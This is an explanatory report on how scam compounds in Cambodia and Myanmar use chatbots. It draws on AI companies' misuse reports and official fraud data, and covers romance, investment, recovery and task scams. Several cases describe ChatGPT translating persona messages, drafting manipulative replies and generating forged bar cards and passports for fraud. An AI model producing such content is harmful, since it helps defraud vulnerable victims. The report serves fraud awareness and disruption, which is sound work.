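# How scam compounds use chatbots: what AI companies' misuse reports show

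## What are scam compounds, and what can an AI company see of them?

A scam compound is a guarded site where an organised crime group houses workers, many of them trafficked, who defraud people online. Most compounds are in Southeast Asia, especially Cambodia and Myanmar. The work is mostly typing messages to strangers, often in a language the worker barely knows, to win their trust and persuade them to hand over money. Chatbots are useful for this. Since February 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published cases in which people who appeared to work in compounds used its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a smaller number since August 2025. Both companies are AI providers, meaning they run a language model and can see how their customers' accounts use it.

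### The compounds and the people in them

The largest compounds resemble small towns. Survivors interviewed for *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), described multi-storey buildings behind high walls topped with barbed wire, with armed guards outside and supermarkets, restaurants, brothels and casinos inside. Some sites covered more than 500 acres. Other operations fit into a hotel, a gated house or a single apartment, and police raids have pushed more of them into smaller sites like these.

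Using satellite images and reports from the ground, INTERPOL found in June 2025 that 74% of compounds were in the Mekong region, which includes Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, an academic study of romance fraud, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) identified more than 500 suspected sites in those three countries and the Philippines. They used open sources, undercover contacts on Telegram, NGO reports and trafficking victims' accounts, and they expect that many more sites exist.

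The owner of a scam compound often doesn't run the scams inside it. *Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry* (Wu, 2025) describes a common model in which a developer builds the property, leases space to several companies and relies on local elites for protection. In April 2026, the U.S. Treasury accused a sitting Cambodian senator of collecting rent from scam groups in his casinos and resorts and supplying them with uniformed guards (*Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Senator Kok An and Scam Center Network Defrauding Americans*). The industry grew out of casinos that served Chinese gamblers, some of which turned to online fraud when the pandemic kept their customers away. Most of the syndicates are of Chinese origin, according to McPherson of Reuters. Because one compound can hold several scam businesses, a set of chatbot accounts that a provider ties to one operation (an account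 cluster) may belong to a single tenant, and banning those accounts may not affect the other businesses there.

The current UN estimate of the scam workforce, which OHCHR published in February 2026, is at least 300,000 people from 66 countries, including those who work willingly. Nobody has counted the workers, and OHCHR did no survey of its own. It relied on earlier estimates by other bodies, including the United States Institute of Peace in 2024 and INTERPOL in 2025. OHCHR believes that criminal networks deceived most of these people about the job or its conditions. Typically, recruits answer an advertisement for technology or customer-service work, and when they arrive, the operators take their passports and use debt and violence to force them to scam. Some recruits know what the work is before they come, but aid groups told OHCHR that they describe the same abuse as the rest.

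In its current estimate, released on 21 July 2026, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) puts 2025 scam losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. The Associated Press reported the range in *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026) but didn't explain how UNODC reached it. The range covers losses from scam offences across the whole region, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN warns South-East Asia's organised crime networks now global, tech‑driven* (2026), so it can include fraud with no compound behind it. It excludes American victims, who matter here because several of the published chatbot cases involve them. The U.S. Treasury cites a US government estimate, also without giving a method, that Americans lost at least $10 billion to Southeast Asian scam operations in 2024.

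### Who does what

Most people in a scam business never handle the money. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, including 115 low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 people in higher positions, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers worked out who did what in one Myanmar division of about 300 staff, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that the division's personnel staff confirmed. About 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built trust. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, ran the technical systems and managed everyone else.

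The study's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but one division is weak evidence for so broad a claim. The split of roles seems better supported, since interviewees consistently described junior staff making first contact and building trust.

These junior workers follow scripts and write as a persona, an invented person with a name, photographs and a life story. In the first few conversations they must find out the target's age, job, family, hobbies and experience of investing, and the team then decides whether the person is worth more time. One Malaysian survivor remembered scripted dialogues to copy and paste, and training in how to give the target "emotional value". Once the target trusts the persona, the worker passes the conversation to a senior colleague, who introduces the investment. The money typically goes through mule accounts (bank accounts that other people lend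 or sell to criminals), then into cryptocurrency, and then through brokers back into ordinary banks.

So most of the work is text conversation across a language barrier. This is the part a chatbot can do most easily and the part an AI provider is most likely to see.

### The scams, and their three stages

The published cases keep returning to a few kinds of fraud.

In a romance-baiting scam, also called "pig butchering", a fake friend or lover spends weeks or months gaining the target's trust and then recommends an investment platform that the scammers control. The platform shows invented profits and often pays out small sums at first, but it stops paying once the target has invested a lot and tries to withdraw it.

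A task scam offers pay for trivial online tasks and shows the target a growing balance of "earnings". The target must deposit their own money to reach the next task or withdraw the balance.

In a recovery scam, scammers target people who have already lost money to fraud. They pose as lawyers or officials, falsely promise to get the money back, and ask for fees or deposits in advance.

Types of scam can overlap. One network in the published cases ran a fake dating agency whose customers had to pay for "missions", which makes it both a romance scam and a task scam.

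In *Scam operations* (2025) and again in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI divides all of these scams into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact. In the zing, the scammer stirs up an emotion, such as attraction, excitement about a deal or fear of a loss, that makes the target easier to manipulate. In the sting, the scammer takes the money.

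An invented case shows how the ping, zing and sting fit together. Martin, a widower in Ohio, posts a photograph of a trout in a Facebook group for anglers. In the ping, a worker in Cambodia who reads little English asks a chatbot for a friendly reply from a woman who fishes, and posts it under the name Claire. Martin answers, and the two move to WhatsApp. In the zing, the worker spends five weeks pasting Martin's messages into the chatbot, which translates them into Chinese and writes warm replies in American English about grief, grandchildren and the cabin Claire hopes to buy. By the end of the five weeks, Martin waits for her message every morning. Then a team leader takes over as Claire and shows him a trading site. His first $500 turns into $640, which he withdraws without trouble. In the sting, he deposits $60,000, and when he asks for it back, the site requires a 15% "tax" before it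 will release any of the money.

The stages can overlap. A text message that offers absurdly high pay for an hour's work is both ping and zing. Scammers also don't have to use a chatbot at all three stages, and in Martin's case the team leader might well carry out the last one without it.

### What the provider sees of Martin and Claire

The provider holds the worker's prompts and the model's replies, including Martin's words, which the worker pasted in. It also holds any images the worker uploaded, such as screenshots of the chat, and any the model made. Like most online services, it has records of sign-up and payment details, hours of use, and the network address behind each session, though a VPN (a service that routes traffic through somewhere else) can disguise that address. If the scam business has connected its software to the model through an API, which lets programs send requests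 without a person typing them, the provider sees those requests too.

This can give a detailed picture of an office. The fake dating agency, which OpenAI placed "very likely" in Cambodia, had ChatGPT write daily status reports that listed the targets, the staff assigned to them and a "kill" value, meaning the sum the scammers hoped to take at the end. Its staff also used the model to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. In isolated cases, users said they worked in scams, for instance by giving "scammer" as their occupation when they asked for tax advice.

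Even so, the location is an inference. OpenAI cited what the network's users had written about themselves and how the activity matched public reporting on Cambodian scam operations, but it published no connection data.

The provider cannot see much of Martin's story. It does not see WhatsApp, so it cannot tell whether the worker sent Claire's reply as written, changed it or threw it away. Evidence from outside the AI service, called an off-platform signal, sometimes fills that gap. One scam operation happened to text an OpenAI investigator, so OpenAI could describe how the operation's fake investment group on WhatsApp looked to a newcomer. Half a dozen accounts chatted about their trades, and scammers were behind all of them.

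The provider can't see payments either. Martin's $60,000 passes through his bank and perhaps a cryptocurrency exchange, so the provider learns of it only if someone in the compound types the figure into the chatbot. The dating agency's chats suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI wrote that it could not verify this. Even precise figures may be unreliable, since a worker who reports to a violent boss has reasons to exaggerate.

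The provider may or may not learn who the victim is. It has no knowledge of Martin's identity beyond what the scammers write, and they may refer to a victim by full name or only as "the client in Ohio". The dating agency's status reports did identify its victims.

It is even harder for an AI company to tell whether the worker is a prisoner, because a captive's prompt can read exactly like a volunteer's, though some chats contain hints. People with far better access also struggle to tell. Between September 2022 and December 2024, some 6,364 people were officially removed from one special economic zone in Laos, and only 25 of them were formally recognized as trafficking victims. OHCHR, citing US State Department figures, treats this as a sign of poor screening, not as evidence that the rest were free.

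### Why the published cases are not a count

OpenAI's first scam case, in February 2025, concerned a newly established operation in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write romance-scam messages. Anthropic followed that August. Meta instead reports on scam accounts it removes from its own platforms, including Facebook and WhatsApp, and has exchanged information with OpenAI about some of the groups involved.

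These publications include a case only if the company noticed the accounts, investigated them and thought the findings worth publishing. By February 2026 OpenAI had taken down what it called "many" scam operations in a year, and its report of that month describes two. The publications leave out scammers who used ChatGPT without attracting attention and those who used a model that nobody monitors. The run of Cambodian cases may reflect where the scammers are, or it may partly reflect where investigators have learned to look. The cases can show that scammers use chatbots in a certain way, but not how many do so or whether the number is rising.

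In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Scam operations* that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to commit them. This is the closest the company has come to a count. It gave no method for the estimate, which depends on how much of the scammers' use it can recognise.

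## How do scammers use chatbots in romance, investment and recovery fraud?

Scammers use chatbots mostly to translate. Translation was the most common request in the first scam case OpenAI published, in February 2025, and in a recovery scam it published a year later. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that most of scammers' requests to ChatGPT were for simple tasks like this. Scammers also asked for life stories, sales posts, lawyer-style letters and, in one case, forged credentials.

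### A romance scam that began with golf

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to be in Cambodia and whose users seemed to work mainly in Chinese. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies. Meta then investigated the activity on its own platforms and reported in *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024) that it had traced it to what appeared to be a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. The link to a compound is Meta's judgement, and neither company published the evidence for it.

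From the text that passed through its models, OpenAI pieced together six stages:

1. **Public comment.** The scammers replied to a man's post on Facebook, X or Instagram, usually about golf and occasionally about politics. The reply often ended with a question, probably to draw an answer.
2. **Direct messages.** They produced short, chatty lines that read like one side of a private conversation. OpenAI couldn't see where these lines went, so it calls this stage likely.
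3. **A move to another app.** Often within days, the persona suggested a more secure messaging app. She said that she didn't trust social media, or that she was about to travel somewhere without access to it.
4. **Romance.** The messages became affectionate and then intimate. If the man asked for photographs, the persona made excuses.
5. **Talk of money.** She boasted of a large profit from foreign exchange, cryptocurrency or gold, often thanks to a relative who worked in finance, and offered to guide him through the same trades.
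6. **Fraud.** The scammers urged him to put money into a trading app and talked up his profits. Whenever he tried to withdraw them, they gave a reason why he couldn't, such as an unpaid fee.

The targets were typically men whose public profiles suggested they were over 40, and many worked in medicine. Some of the posts the scammers answered were months or years old, which suggests they were searching for a type of man rather than following live conversations. OpenAI thinks the focus on golf was deliberate but doesn't say why. The scammers may have used it as a rough sign of wealth, since the fake dating agency in a later case used "golf" as an advertising keyword alongside "yachts" and "fine dining".

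A year later, OpenAI described these targets as American men in their 40s. The original account gives their age as "over 40" and doesn't mention nationality. Meta wrote that the compound was trying to reach people in Japanese and Chinese. The original account is probably more reliable.

Each social media account showed one or more pictures of a young woman. OpenAI judged that the scammers had copied at least some of these from real models or influencers. Two of the accounts it published used pictures of the same American fashion and beauty influencer.

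When the scammers asked the model to write a reply, they sometimes specified a tone, such as that of a flirty young woman, and provided a long biography of the persona, including her name, education, job, location and hobbies. They typically also described her as dabbling in online investment, so the subject was already part of her life before she first brought up money.

People in the compounds think about such details. A survivor from Myawaddy, in Myanmar, told Gressel and colleagues that her persona was a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Her team picked that industry because most men wouldn't ask much about it and because it made the persona look as if she didn't need their money.

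### How a chat passes through the model

The operators used ChatGPT for the public comments, but they more often used it to translate what looked like live chats from Chinese into Japanese or English and back.

An invented evening from Martin and Claire's chat shows what this involves. Martin writes on WhatsApp, "Pulled the boat out today. First fall doing it without Carol." The worker copies this into the chatbot and asks, in Chinese, what it means. After reading the translation, he asks why anyone would pull a boat out, and the chatbot explains that owners in cold states take their boats out of the water before winter. His script for the week calls for sympathy and questions about daily habits. He asks the chatbot, in Chinese, to write as a warm American woman in her fifties, saying that Claire is sorry and asking whether Martin has eaten. The chatbot returns, "The first one's the hardest.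 Did you at least get a decent supper in you?" The worker pastes that into WhatsApp. Martin answers that he had soup, and the worker copies that into the chatbot too.

The worker used a script to decide what Claire should say. The chatbot translated Martin's messages for the worker and put the worker's Chinese replies into English that an American might write.

Insiders describe a similar routine. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of their interviewees about AI from late 2024 into 2025, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT daily. Thirty described instructions to access it through a VPN. Interviewees also said they had strict orders to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance.

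All 34 interviewees used ChatGPT, mainly to translate messages, rewrite rough drafts in a set style such as "upper-class professional", and write replies after they pasted in a victim's last messages or the whole chat. The researchers found the interviewees through aid groups, survivor networks and field contacts, so the result suggests that using ChatGPT was common by then, but not that every compound uses it.

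Most of these requests look harmless on their own. Someone with a real friend in Ohio could ask for the same translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts translation in a "gray zone" of requests that can be innocent or abusive depending on their context, and that ambiguity is probably why the model so often complied.

### Fake experts and a staged group chat

Investment scams often need several fake personas, while a romance scam can use just one. Two operations that OpenAI reported in October 2025, both likely in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to help create several personas for investment scams.

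The first had the model write detailed biographies of fictitious investment experts and trading firm employees. The scammers then asked for social media messages in those characters' voices. Often they pasted in what appeared to be a target's message and asked the model to continue the conversation as the character. A worker who uses the model this way no longer has to decide what to say next, as he does when he uses it only to translate.

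OpenAI presents this operation as more elaborate than most, while Gressel and colleagues class drafting replies from chat history as routine. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI was describing most interactions, while Gressel and colleagues counted people. A worker who has a chatbot translate fifty messages a day and draft two replies would count in the study as a user of drafted replies, even though nearly all of his requests would be for translations.

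The second operation used ChatGPT to write text messages, which it sent in bulk to American phone numbers. The texts invited people to WhatsApp groups with names similar to a legitimate investment firm's. One text happened to reach an OpenAI investigator. In the staged group, one account played the "investment expert" and the others played investors with varying experience and confidence. Eventually, the expert would suggest that the newcomer invest too.

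The scammers had translated the entire conversation from Chinese in a single block, including both the hesitant investor's doubts and the expert's reassurance, so it must have been scripted before anyone posted it. The workers only had to post each line from the right account. WhatsApp later banned the groups, and the scammers explained away the bans to their targets.

One operation gave the model a particular target's words and asked for a reply, while the other used the model to prepare a scene it could reuse for every newcomer.

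### Lawyers who promise to get the money back

In February 2026, OpenAI described a recovery scam it named "False Witness", which it said was "very likely" in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to create content for at least six fake law firms. They also impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online fraud.

Victims came across the firms through social media posts and online ads. OpenAI checked public sources and found no evidence of state bar licences. Some of the firms' street addresses didn't appear to exist, and the same "attorneys" sometimes appeared at several firms. Website visitors could reach a lawyer only through a messaging app. One website imitated IC3, and its "file a complaint" button sent people trying to report a fraud to a Telegram account, where they could be defrauded again.

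In messages drafted with ChatGPT, the scammers claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which actually tries people for war crimes and similar offences. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all of the victim's money, then demanded a 15% "service fee" before handing it over. The promise and the demand can seem consistent to a victim who believes the money is already in an account. They asked other victims for "consultation fees" or a deposit to activate an account. The scammers wanted payment in cryptocurrency, with a screenshot of the transfer as proof.

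Translation was again the most common use. The scammers translated messages to and from their targets on private messaging apps, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. They used a smaller group of accounts to forge documents, including attorney registration records and a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. They also drew up fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from asking anyone else for advice.

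OpenAI links the case to an FBI alert of August 2025. The alert doesn't mention AI. It covers fake law firms in general, which the FBI says target vulnerable people, particularly the elderly. Some of the tactics it describes resemble those of the investment scams. For instance, the supposed lawyers may add a victim to a WhatsApp group with other "attorneys" and foreign "bank processors", who say the victim must first pay bank fees.

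The alert also warns of callers who know the exact amounts and dates of the victim's earlier transfers. This suggests some of these groups either committed the first fraud or got its records from whoever did. The FBI had also issued alerts about recovery fraud in 2023 and 2024. It says victims reported losing more than $9.9 million to fictitious law firms between February 2023 and February 2024, but nobody has shown how much of this, if any, went to the group behind False Witness.

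### What the model added

Compounds had most of what they needed for these scams before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. ProPublica interviewed Fan, a young Chinese man who took what he thought was a marketing job in Cambodia in 2021 and ended up in a scam business. He posed as a woman and worked in a team of eight people, who each had ten phones. His employers bought photographs and videos for the personas from websites that cater to scammers. One site sold a set of 197 pictures of a muscular man for $12. Fan steered his targets towards a brokerage that the scammers controlled, and when someone began to deposit large sums, he typically handed the phone to his boss.

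Scammers also had scripts. ProPublica obtained more than 200 training documents, some with talking points for a story about an aunt or uncle with inside information. In October 2021, a woman calling herself Jessica told an accountant near San Francisco that her rich uncle in Hong Kong had analysts who knew where the price of gold would move. A similar relative, who works in finance, appears in the fifth stage of the February 2025 case. Fake trading sites are also cheap. A trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a replica with source code cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

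Scammers used translation software even before they had chatbots. Fan's first targets were Germans, and he speaks no German, so he ran all his chats through it. Scammers still use older tools, and C4ADS (2026) lists Google Translate and DeepL alongside ChatGPT among the products that help them overcome language barriers.

Chatbots seem to improve these scams by making messages sound more natural and helping workers write them faster. The clearest account comes from Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who says he spent four months in KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar. His story appears in a Reuters article published by Insurance Journal, *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). Okindo wrote to American real estate agents, posing as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer who had grown rich on cryptocurrency. His bosses gave him a day-by-day script for a week of messages,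 including when to discuss property and when to bring up crypto. He used the free version of ChatGPT for what the script lacked. It gave him local expressions, and when an agent asked about crypto or a town's housing market, he pasted in the question and got a credible answer.

Ordinary translation software can't do that second job. It only translates what the worker writes, so it can't help a worker who needs to discuss house prices in Alabama but knows nothing about them.

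Okindo had to keep at least ten conversations going at once. Reuters couldn't verify all of his story, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds, and the outline of his story matched what about a dozen other forced workers had said. A Burmese man who was forced to work as a scammer in 2022 told Reuters that ChatGPT let him court dozens of people at the same time with poems and flirtatious messages.

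Chatbots also make it easier to switch languages. Gressel and colleagues list Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian among the languages workers now use, and describe the results as native-level. That description is based on interviews, and people who can't read a language are poor judges of how well a chatbot writes it.

More recently, scammers have also begun to use the model to make some of their fake images and documents. The romance scammers of February 2025 copied photographs from influencers, but the False Witness group generated a bar card. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes scammers in the Cambodian border city of Poipet who still used the model mainly for translation and personas, but also generated forged passports and a picture of a cryptocurrency trading screen. Such a picture can support a lie about profits, but the scammers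 still need a working site or some other way to collect the money.

None of these accounts compares a team's earnings before and after it started using a chatbot. Workers say the chatbot made them faster and more convincing, which is plausible, but how much extra money it brought in is unknown.

### Failed attempts and claimed losses

OpenAI saw many of the February 2025 scammers' attempts fail. Some of the conversations they pasted into ChatGPT ended with the target calling it a scam or telling them to go away. Some of their social media posts drew no response.

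These failures may have had causes other than poor writing by the model. Scams that start with strangers lose nearly everyone at the first message, and ProPublica reported that only a tiny percentage of the people contacted by workers like Fan responded favourably. A fluent comment may also go unread if the golf post it appears under is a year old. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that how a scam reaches people significantly affects its success, however much AI the scammers use, but said its evidence was too fragmentary to compare operations reliably.

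Some of the February 2025 conversations mentioned individual transactions worth thousands of dollars. OpenAI took this as a sign that the scammers had defrauded at least some of their targets, though it couldn't see whether any money had moved. The False Witness messages also suggested that victims lost thousands of dollars each, but OpenAI couldn't verify those losses either.

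## How do they use chatbots in fake job and task scams?

In the two task scams that OpenAI reported in the first half of 2025, the scammers used ChatGPT mainly for translation, as the romance scammers did. They translated chats between a fake employer and the people it had supposedly hired. They also used ChatGPT to write job offers, proofread fake company websites and, at least once, invent a conversation among several people about their earnings. These job offers went to people who would work from home and lose money, unlike the fake adverts that lure workers into compounds.

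### How the money works

A task scam shows people fake earnings on a screen, then charges them real money to withdraw them. Suppose Ruth, a school cook in Hull, gets a text message offering part-time work. A "mentor" on Telegram gives her access to a website that credits her £1 for each product she rates, in sets of 40. The example is invented, but its steps follow OpenAI's cases and the victims' reports in *Paying to get paid* (2024), an analysis by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

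| Day | What happens | Balance on the screen | Ruth's real gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | She rates 40 products and withdraws her £40 | £0 | +£40 |
| Tuesday | She earns another £40, then pays a £100 deposit to open the next set | £140 | −£60 |
| Wednesday | The new set includes a "special" task with a large bonus and brings in £300 | £440 | −£60 |
| Thursday | She tries to withdraw and has to pay a £350 "activation fee" | £790 | −£410 |
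| Friday | The mentor asks for a £500 "tax deposit" | £790 | −£410 if she refuses, −£910 if she pays |

Monday's £40 is the only money Ruth ever receives. Many victims told the FTC that they got small payouts like this at first, which made them trust the system.

On Thursday, Ruth is £60 down and believes she has £440 waiting. If she refuses to pay the fee, she gives up the £440 and has to accept that the £60 is gone. The FTC describes victims in this position who paid to avoid losing the earnings they were shown and expected to get their deposits back too.

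She also has a financial reason to pay. The mentor has told her that the £350 will come back with her wages. If that is true, paying gets her £440 that she would otherwise lose. If it is false, she loses another £350. Paying therefore looks worthwhile if she thinks the site is more than 44% likely to be honest (350/790). On Friday the demand rises to £500, but her balance now includes the £350, so she would give up £790 by refusing. The break-even chance drops to 39% (500/1,290). As long as she still trusts the site, each payment makes the next one seem more worthwhile.

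Repeated fees should weaken that trust, so the scammers work to maintain it. According to the FTC, they often invite hesitant people to a group chat, where fake experienced workers tell success stories. Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Job Scams Involving Performing Tasks On Online Platforms* (2025) describes payments that rise gradually. Victims realised they had been scammed only when the deposit became too large or they couldn't withdraw their earnings. Neither the FTC nor the Singapore police say how many people who pay once pay again.

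### Five-star reviews for luxury brands

OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), first published that February, describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to be in Cambodia. Their users mostly asked the model to translate short messages between Urdu and English. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the scammers or their targets used Urdu.

The scammers used two main personas. The "recruiter" posted adverts for well-paid remote work, and the "mentor" followed up and taught people how to do the job. The mentor persona accounted for more of the activity, probably because one advert can reach many people but each new recruit needs a conversation. OpenAI doesn't say whether different workers ran the two personas.

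The mentors claimed to be hiring for luxury design, fashion and travel brands. The scammers had websites that seemed to copy those brands' names and appearance, and they occasionally asked ChatGPT to proofread the text. From the prompts and the model's replies, OpenAI pieced together eight stages:

1. The recruiter advertised remote work on online forums, with pay such as $300 a day plus bonuses for a few hours' work.
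2. The mentor contacted possible recruits on messaging apps and explained the task, which was to submit five-star reviews to a luxury brand's site, supposedly to boost its ratings.
3. The mentor reassured them that the company was long established. If someone seemed uneasy, the mentor claimed to have been scammed in the past too, but said that this job was safe.
4. Training followed, usually on Telegram. The target got a "training account", had to file 25 to 35 reviews a day, and saw the "earnings" rise rapidly.
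5. The mentor offered a "special" or "ultimate" review with a higher bonus and told the target how rare it was and how lucky they were.
6. Once the earnings reached a certain level, the mentor demanded an "activation fee" before the target could withdraw them. If necessary, the mentor urged the target to borrow from friends or family.
7. If the target balked, the mentor became more and more aggressive, compared them with more efficient workers and warned that they would lose their earnings.
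8. If the target paid, the mentor made excuses for why the money still wasn't available, and often asked for more.

This account combines many conversations. OpenAI couldn't follow any one person from the advert to the last excuse, and several stages depended on how the target reacted.

The scammers used ChatGPT for only a small part of the scheme. OpenAI reports that they used it to translate, write messages in the two personas' voices and do some proofreading, but doesn't mention anyone using it to build the training accounts. The rising balance, which gives the target a reason to pay, probably came from ordinary software. ChatGPT let the mentor explain that balance, and argue about it, in the target's language.

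Many targets didn't believe the mentor. Some were openly sceptical, and others stopped replying, and the scammers had the model write messages asking them why. OpenAI concluded that probably few of the people the scam reached ended up paying. Some conversations and online reports suggested that at least some victims did put money in, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

An offer of paid work rating or "liking" things online is a warning sign. The FTC tells job seekers that paying people to do this is illegal and that no honest company does it.

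### A text message to the wrong number

The task scam in OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), first published that June, used far more languages. Like Martin's scammer, its Chinese-speaking operators, who were likely in Cambodia, translated chats between Chinese and other languages, most notably English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda (spoken mainly in Rwanda) and Haitian Creole.

OpenAI describes the operation as highly centralised. With a chatbot, one Chinese-speaking office could try its offer in Rwanda or Haiti without hiring speakers of the local languages. OpenAI doesn't say how many targets the operators found in each language or how natural the messages sounded to those targets. The investigators themselves used AI translation tools to read the chats.

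The name "Wrong Number" comes from a job offer that the operators wrote with ChatGPT and texted to what appeared to be random British mobile numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The network sent another cold message to eight phone numbers at once, none of them in the recipient's contacts, and one person left the group immediately.

The text sent people to WhatsApp, and from there the scammers passed them to a "mentor" on Telegram. BonChat, another messaging app, also came up in some of the activity. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) explains that scammers move people between apps to avoid detection, because each service sees only a small part of the scam.

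The scammers used ChatGPT to write the text message, but apparently not the introductory messages on WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenAI describes those as routine messages that would suit almost any conversation. The scammers may have written them long before, copied them from another group or used a different model, and they could reuse them without asking for new ones. They used ChatGPT again once people replied, to steer the conversation in a particular direction.

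The model's role is hard to judge by counting messages. Unsolicited job offers were a minority of what the network generated, but each one could be sent to many phones, while a translated reply usually went to one person.

The offers were implausible. The network promised more than $5 for a single TikTok like, but OpenAI found sellers on online marketplaces charging less than $10 for 1,000 likes, or under one cent each. The network was therefore offering more than 500 times what some sellers charged.

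OpenAI first described its three stages of a scam, the ping, zing and sting, in this case, and its June 2025 report gives the most detail on the zing and the sting. During the zing, the operators mixed instructions about tasks with encouraging messages about earnings and bonuses. Some targets saw a running total of what they had "earned" or received a small payment. At least once, a user asked ChatGPT to write an entire conversation in which several personas discussed their earnings. Victims had told the FTC about similar group chats six months earlier, so their accounts and OpenAI's evidence from the operators' use of ChatGPT support each other.

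The scammers asked for money in several ways. Some targets had to pay a deposit of up to several hundred dollars soon after joining. Others had to pay a "handling fee" on an investment, or buy cryptocurrency and send it to a "merchant" with a promise of reimbursement. In one Telegram message that OpenAI published, the scammers asked for only £20 in cryptocurrency. Such a small request was probably a way to get the target used to paying, like Ruth's first deposit.

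### Was the scooter scheme the same operation?

The same fake employers kept turning up in the Wrong Number chats, including Hyesung Advertising and Lightning Shared Scooter Co (LSSC). Others had already accused both of running task scams online. OpenAI didn't verify what the companies were, but it found that Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users, likely in Cambodia, had generated messages that supposedly came from them.

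In August 2025, Meta announced that it, WhatsApp and OpenAI had disrupted scams run from a criminal scam centre in Cambodia. The scams included payments for fake likes, cryptocurrency investments and a "rent-a-scooter pyramid scheme". (The same announcement gave a total of 6.8 million banned WhatsApp accounts, but that covers scam centres in general.)

Meta is very probably describing the "Wrong Number" operation, though it never uses that name. It introduces its account with "As OpenAI reported" and describes the same sequence, in which a text message written with ChatGPT leads to WhatsApp, then to Telegram, then to paid TikTok likes and a cryptocurrency deposit. OpenAI's June report also names a scooter company. Still, Meta refers to several scam attempts, and some may go beyond what OpenAI described in June. Neither company has published a list of accounts that would show how far the two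 cases overlap.

OpenAI wrote only that the activity likely came from Cambodia. If Meta's announcement describes the same case, Meta later linked that activity to a scam centre. Meta didn't publish its evidence for the link.

The two companies don't explain how renting scooters was supposed to make money. Parts of OpenAI's account fit a pyramid scheme, in which newcomers' payments fund the earnings of earlier members, and members have to keep recruiting. The operators encouraged targets to bring in new members, sometimes by hosting dinners. Public reports that OpenAI cites suggest that some of the scam companies charged substantial joining fees and used part of the money to pay existing "employees" just enough to keep them involved. In such a scheme, the £40 that Ruth withdrew on Monday would be another victim's money.

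This may also explain why people defended the companies on social media. OpenAI judged that these were genuine users, but doesn't say how it told them apart from the scammers' own accounts. People who have received a few payments and haven't yet tried to withdraw a large balance have little reason to complain, and those who have recruited friends have a reason to insist that the company is real.

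The evidence that people lost money is better. In some of the chats, "employees" demanded refunds, which suggests that they had paid. Reports from outside ChatGPT also suggested this. OpenAI concluded that at least some people had paid the fake employers, but did not estimate how many or how much.

### What task scams cost

Official loss figures usually cover all job scams, not just task scams. The figures here also don't separate compounds from other scammers, or scams that used a chatbot from those that didn't.

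The newest figures come from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*, published in August. In the first half of 2026, the police recorded 2,247 job scams, with losses totalling S$34.9 million and averaging S$15,534 per case. Job scam losses fell by 45.5% from a year earlier, while losses from all scams fell by 17.9%. Online task scams remained a major type. Scams that offered people pay to like, follow or share posts were less common but had increased sharply.

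Task scam victims may lose more than the average for all job scams, which was S$22,163 in 2025 according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. In a November 2025 advisory, the police reported at least 215 cases since October involving online tasks, fake online shops and paid surveys, all of which required upfront payments. Losses totalled at least S$10.6 million, or about S$49,000 per case. A few very large losses could account for much of the gap between the two averages.

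In the United States, the FBI's IC3 recorded $362.9 million in losses to employment fraud in 2025. The FTC, which collects reports separately, received 25,002 reports of job scams and fake business opportunities in the last quarter of 2025, with losses of $150.4 million, according to KJRH's *Job recruitment scams could cost job seekers thousands of dollars*.

The FTC's attempt to count task scams separately is the most careful one, though it is now two years old. Its staff read a random sample of 500 job-scam reports for each year and estimated what share described task scams. They found none in the 2020 sample, 5.6% in 2023 and 38.8% in the first half of 2024. Applying these shares to all job-scam reports, they estimated about 5,000 task-scam reports in 2023 and about 20,000 in the first half of 2024. The 38.8% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is far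 too small to explain the rise.

People reported losing $223 million to all job scams in the first half of 2024, but the FTC did not estimate losses from task scams alone. If task scams cost victims as much on average as other job scams, their share would be about $87 million. The real share was probably higher, since figures from the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that collects scam reports in North America, point to significantly higher average losses in task scams (Alabama Political Reporter, 2026). The bureau's count of employment scams of all kinds roughly doubled, from 11,748 in 2024 to 23,234 in 2025.

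All of these totals depend on victims reporting the fraud. The FTC cites a 2021 study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

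## How much of the conversation with victims is automated?

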